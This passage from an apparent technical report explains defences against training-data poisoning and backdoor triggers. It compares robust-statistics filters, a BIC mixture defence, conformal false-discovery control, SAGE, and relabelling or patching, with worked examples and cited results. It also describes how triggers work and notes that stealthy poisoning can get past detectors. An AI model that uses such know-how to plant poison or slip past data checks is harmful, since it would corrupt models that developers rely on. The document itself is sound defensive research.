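| 2% | 20 | 46.6 | 13.6 |
| 50% | 500 | 23.8 | 55.9 |

At a 2% chance of attack, the test makes GraCeFul worth using, although GradSentry without a test has a lower expected loss, at 10.6 units. At 50%, the test more than doubles GraCeFul's expected loss, because the harm from the attacks it misses outweighs the value of the clean data it saves. GraCeFul's expected loss is the same with or without the test when the chance of attack is about 26%.

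### Stopping when the spread looks normal

Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which a class varies most, but deletes the same number of images no matter how large that variation is. Filters from robust statistics use the same direction, but delete samples only while the variation is larger than clean data could produce.

In an invented example of one round, a dataset has 950 clean samples and 50 poisoned ones. Along the direction of greatest variation, the clean samples average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the poisoned ones all sit at 8. The developer knows that the clean samples' scores can't total more than 1,200.

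1. Find the average position of all 1,000 samples, which is 0.4, and score each sample by its squared distance from that point. A poisoned sample scores 7.6², or about 57.8.
2. Add up the scores. The poisoned samples contribute about 2,888 and the clean ones about 1,102, for a total of 3,990.
3. Compare the total with 2,400, twice the most that clean samples could contribute. If it is lower, stop.
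4. Otherwise, delete each sample with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. All 50 poisoned samples go, along with about 1,102/57.8 ≈ 19 clean ones.
5. Start again with the rest. Their scores now add up to about 930, so the filter stops.

With 1,000 clean samples and no poison, the total would be about 1,000 and the filter would stop before deleting anything.

The guarantee follows from steps 3 and 4. If the total score is more than twice what clean samples can contribute, more than half of it must come from poisoned samples. Each sample's chance of deletion is proportional to its score, so each round deletes more poisoned samples than clean ones on average. The filter therefore deletes, on average, no more clean samples than there were poisoned samples initially. With ten poisoned samples among 100,000, it would delete at most ten clean samples on average, while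 a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would delete about 1,000.

All of this depends on knowing how much clean data can vary. If the clean scores in an unusually varied dataset added up to 3,000, the filter in the example would delete clean samples until the total fell below 2,400. SEVER, the best-known filter of this kind for training models, applies the idea to gradients. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out that the assumptions behind such guarantees usually fail in practice when attackers also try to avoid detection.

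A practical version may also leave out the stopping rule. In *BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, Li, Miller and colleagues tested a gradient filter that scores samples similarly but deletes a preset fraction of them. They set the fraction to the true poison rate when there was an attack and to 1% when there wasn't, so the filter deleted 1% of every clean dataset.

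### Letting the data choose the number of poisoned groups

Li and Miller's own defence is for attacks that flip labels. It describes each class as a mixture of groups, called components, and judges the whole description by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = ½ × (number of parameters) × log(number of samples) − (log-likelihood of the data).

A lower value is better. Adding components makes the data more likely under the model, but each one brings extra parameters that raise the first term. The defence works like this:

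1. For each class, fit mixtures with different numbers of components and keep the one with the lowest BIC.
2. For each component, work out how the BIC would change if the component were gone and its samples moved to whichever other components fit them best, in any class. Do the same for a milder change that moves out only the samples that fit another class better.
3. Make the one change that lowers the BIC most, and repeat until no change lowers it.
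4. Delete the samples that have ended up in a class other than the one on their label.

If no change lowers the BIC at the outset, the defence deletes nothing. Nobody has to say in advance how many components are poisoned.

For CIFAR-10, each component has 1,024 parameters, an average and a variance for each of 512 features. With 20,000 images, removing a component lowers the first term by 1,024 × ½ × log 20,000, or about 5,070. The defence will therefore remove a component of 500 images if reassigning them lowers their log-likelihood by an average of less than about ten units per image. Clean images that closely resemble another class can meet that condition.

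On five datasets with no attack, the next table compares the defence with a filter that flags samples whose label disagrees with their ten nearest neighbours. For the image datasets, the researchers used only five classes. Accuracy is for a linear classifier on the two text datasets and a neural network on the others.

| Dataset | Deleted, BIC | Deleted, neighbours | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, BIC | Accuracy, neighbours |
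|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails (TREC05) | 1.8% | 7.5% | 95.2% | 96.8% | 90.0% |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.8% | 19.9% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 90.1% |
| MNIST digits | 4.7% | 1.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 46.0% | 86.3% | 86.4% | 71.5% |
| STL10 photographs | 0% | 50.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 80.0% |

The email figure is uncertain, because the text of the paper gives 789 deleted emails, which would be about 4.5%. Those emails were hard to classify, since a model trained on the others got only 58.6% of them right. Removing them raised accuracy slightly.

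The defence counts any sample it moves to another class as a sign of poisoning, so as a test of whole datasets, it raised false alarms on four of the five. These did little harm because it deleted only the samples it had moved. A gate followed by a filter like GraCeFul would have risked deleting a much larger share of the data with each false alarm.

Under label-flipping attacks, the BIC defence caught between 78% and 96% of the poisoned samples. It should do worse when poisoned samples fit their labels. In a clean-label test on CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate from 93.0% to 45.6%, a rate that would still be a serious failure for most developers.

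### Setting the cut on trusted clean data

A developer with some data known to be clean can use it to choose a false-positive rate in advance. STRIP, a 2019 detector, does this for inputs to a trained model. It blends each input with different clean images and checks how much the model's prediction varies. If the prediction hardly changes, a trigger may be overriding the rest of the image. The developer runs the same test on trusted inputs and sets the threshold so that it flags a chosen share of them, such as 1%.

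A filter can use the same calibration, which makes its loss of clean samples predictable but doesn't eliminate it. A threshold that flags 1% of clean samples will delete about 500 images from a clean set of 50,000, or about 495 clean images if 500 of the 50,000 are poisoned. In Li and Miller's tests, a detector with this rate fixed at 10% lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from 86.3% to 82.5%.

The calibration data has to be trustworthy. In *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) tested two outlier detectors that are meant to set their thresholds at the 95th or 99th percentile of trusted clean scores, but gave them no trusted data. On one set of handwritten digits, a detector wrongly flagged clean samples amounting to 12.5% of the whole dataset, far more than either threshold should allow.

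Müller and colleagues' own filter needs no trusted data. It trains a model, sorts the samples by the probability the model assigns to their labels, and cuts where that probability rises most steeply. A clean dataset also has a steepest rise somewhere, so the filter always makes a cut. It deleted 0.9% to 2.8% of the samples in each of seven clean datasets, which had only 100 to 300 training samples each.

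### Controlling false discoveries

To delete nothing from most clean datasets, a developer can limit the share of deletions that are mistakes, instead of the share of clean samples that the filter deletes. This needs a p-value for each sample, and conformal prediction gives a way to calculate one from any suspicion score:

p = (1 + number of trusted samples with a score at least as high) / (1 + number of trusted samples).

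If four of 999 trusted samples score at least as high as a new one, the new sample's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) builds on the standard result that a clean sample has a p-value of ε or less with a probability of at most ε. This result requires the trusted and new samples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Trusted data from a different source would break this condition.

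The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to control false discoveries. The developer chooses a limit q, such as 5%, and sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest. The procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/n, and the filter deletes the k samples with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share q of the deleted samples will be clean.

On a clean dataset, every deletion is a false discovery, so the false share is 100% if the filter deletes anything and counts as zero if it deletes nothing. The average false share can therefore stay at or below 5% only if the filter deletes nothing from at least 95% of clean datasets. The table compares the two rules on 50,000 images, assuming both catch all the poison.

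| | Fixed 1% clean false-positive rate | False discoveries limited to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | about 500 clean images deleted | nothing deleted in at least 95% of datasets |
| 500 poisoned images | about 495 clean images deleted | about 26 clean images deleted |

However, this procedure needs a lot of trusted data when poison is rare. A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(1 + number of trusted samples). The procedure can delete a group of k poisoned samples that all score higher than the trusted ones only if this minimum is at most kq/n. With q = 5%, that requires about 2,000 trusted samples at a poison rate of 1%, 40,000 at the 0.05% used in the Narcissus test, and more than 12 million for 250 poisoned documents among 155 million. With too little trusted data, the filter will remove nothing whether or not there is an attack.

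Esfandiari and colleagues use conformal p-values for a different task, checking whether someone has poisoned a previously clean data source. They compare the labels that are plausible for an image under the old data with those that are plausible under the new data. Suppose a photograph of a fighter jet carries a trigger that makes models classify it as an airliner. The old data might give p-values of 0.60 for "fighter" and 0.02 for "airliner", and the new data 0.03 and 0.70. With a threshold of 0.05, no label is plausible under both, which suggests tampering.

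If both versions are clean and independent, the correct label will be plausible under both at least 0.95² = 90.25% of the time. Some disagreement is therefore normal, but a much higher rate is evidence of poisoning. In experiments with photographs and traffic signs, Esfandiari and colleagues report error rates close to those of the best earlier method. The test suits a developer who downloads new versions of the same dataset and has kept a trusted copy of an old one.

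### Using verified examples

SAGE needs far less trusted data, because it uses confirmed poisoned images as well as confirmed clean ones. To judge an image, it weights each confirmed image by its similarity to that image, and deletes the image if the poisoned ones have at least half of the total weight.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, SAGE deleted several times as many clean images when its clean examples didn't cover the classes equally. Han and colleagues found that it then also needed about five confirmed poisons to catch as much poison as it otherwise caught with two.

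An invented example shows why balance could matter so much. Suppose the two confirmed poisons are altered pictures of frogs, and SAGE is judging an ordinary picture of a frog. Each poison has a weight of 3, each clean frog picture has a weight of 4, and each clean picture from another class has a weight of 0.1.

| Clean examples | Weight of poison | Weight of clean examples | Poison's share | Result |
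|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 frogs, 18 others | 6 | 9.8 | 38% | kept |
| 20 others | 6 | 2.0 | 75% | deleted |

In the second case, the only verified frogs are poisoned, so SAGE would delete ordinary frogs because they share frog features with the poisoned ones. If someone draws 20 examples at random from ten equally large classes, the chance of missing any particular class is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

All of these tests included poison. On a clean dataset, the result depends on the inspectors, because SAGE deletes nothing until they confirm a poisoned image. If they mistake a clean image for poison, SAGE may delete similar images. People also usually overlook clean-label poison, and SAGE will not remove an attack that the inspectors miss.

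### Doing something milder than deleting

A filter that can't abstain does less harm if the samples it flags aren't removed automatically. One option is to have a person review them. Müller and colleagues suggest giving an expert the samples sorted by suspicion, so that clean samples stay unless the expert also rejects them. This suits wrong labels, which people can see. With clean-label poison, reviewers who miss 86% of it would put most of the poison back, reducing a filter's recall from 95% to about 13%.

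Relabelling keeps a sample but corrects its label. If an attacker has added a trigger to a picture of a cat and labelled it "dog", changing the label back to "cat" teaches the model to ignore the trigger. In *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, the filter left only about 32 of 1,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, but the attack still succeeded 68.9% of the time. Relabelling some of the rejected images and putting them back reduced this to 4.2%. Relabelling without deletion was much less effective, leaving attack success at 79.8%.

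Another option is to overwrite only the suspicious part of a sample. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that detect malicious software and network traffic. The defence sorts the samples labelled harmless into clusters and treats the largest as clean. It trains a model on that cluster and the malicious samples, adds the clusters the model performs best on, and repeats this until 80% of the clusters are included. It then either deletes the remaining clusters or patches them by replacing their most important features with values from samples it treats as clean.

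On network traffic, the trained model's F1 was 86% to 97% with deletion and 91% to 95% with patching. Attack success was at most 6.45% with deletion and 11% with patching. The 80% rule would still alter some samples in a clean dataset, so Severi and colleagues also tried flagging only clusters on which the model's error fell unusually far after it trained on them. This rule can leave every cluster unflagged, and it improved the trained model's performance, especially when they deleted the flagged clusters.

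A developer can also keep every sample by design and limit how much each one can affect the model. Li and Miller's team tested two such methods. One caps each sample's gradient and adds random noise, and the other trains five models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote. On clean CIFAR-10, they lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 82.7% and 80.4% respectively, while the BIC defence deleted 2.7% of the images without lowering accuracy. For one text model, the gradient-capping method reduced accuracy on clean newsgroup posts from 80.6% to 26.4%, perhaps because its settings came from work on a simpler kind of model.
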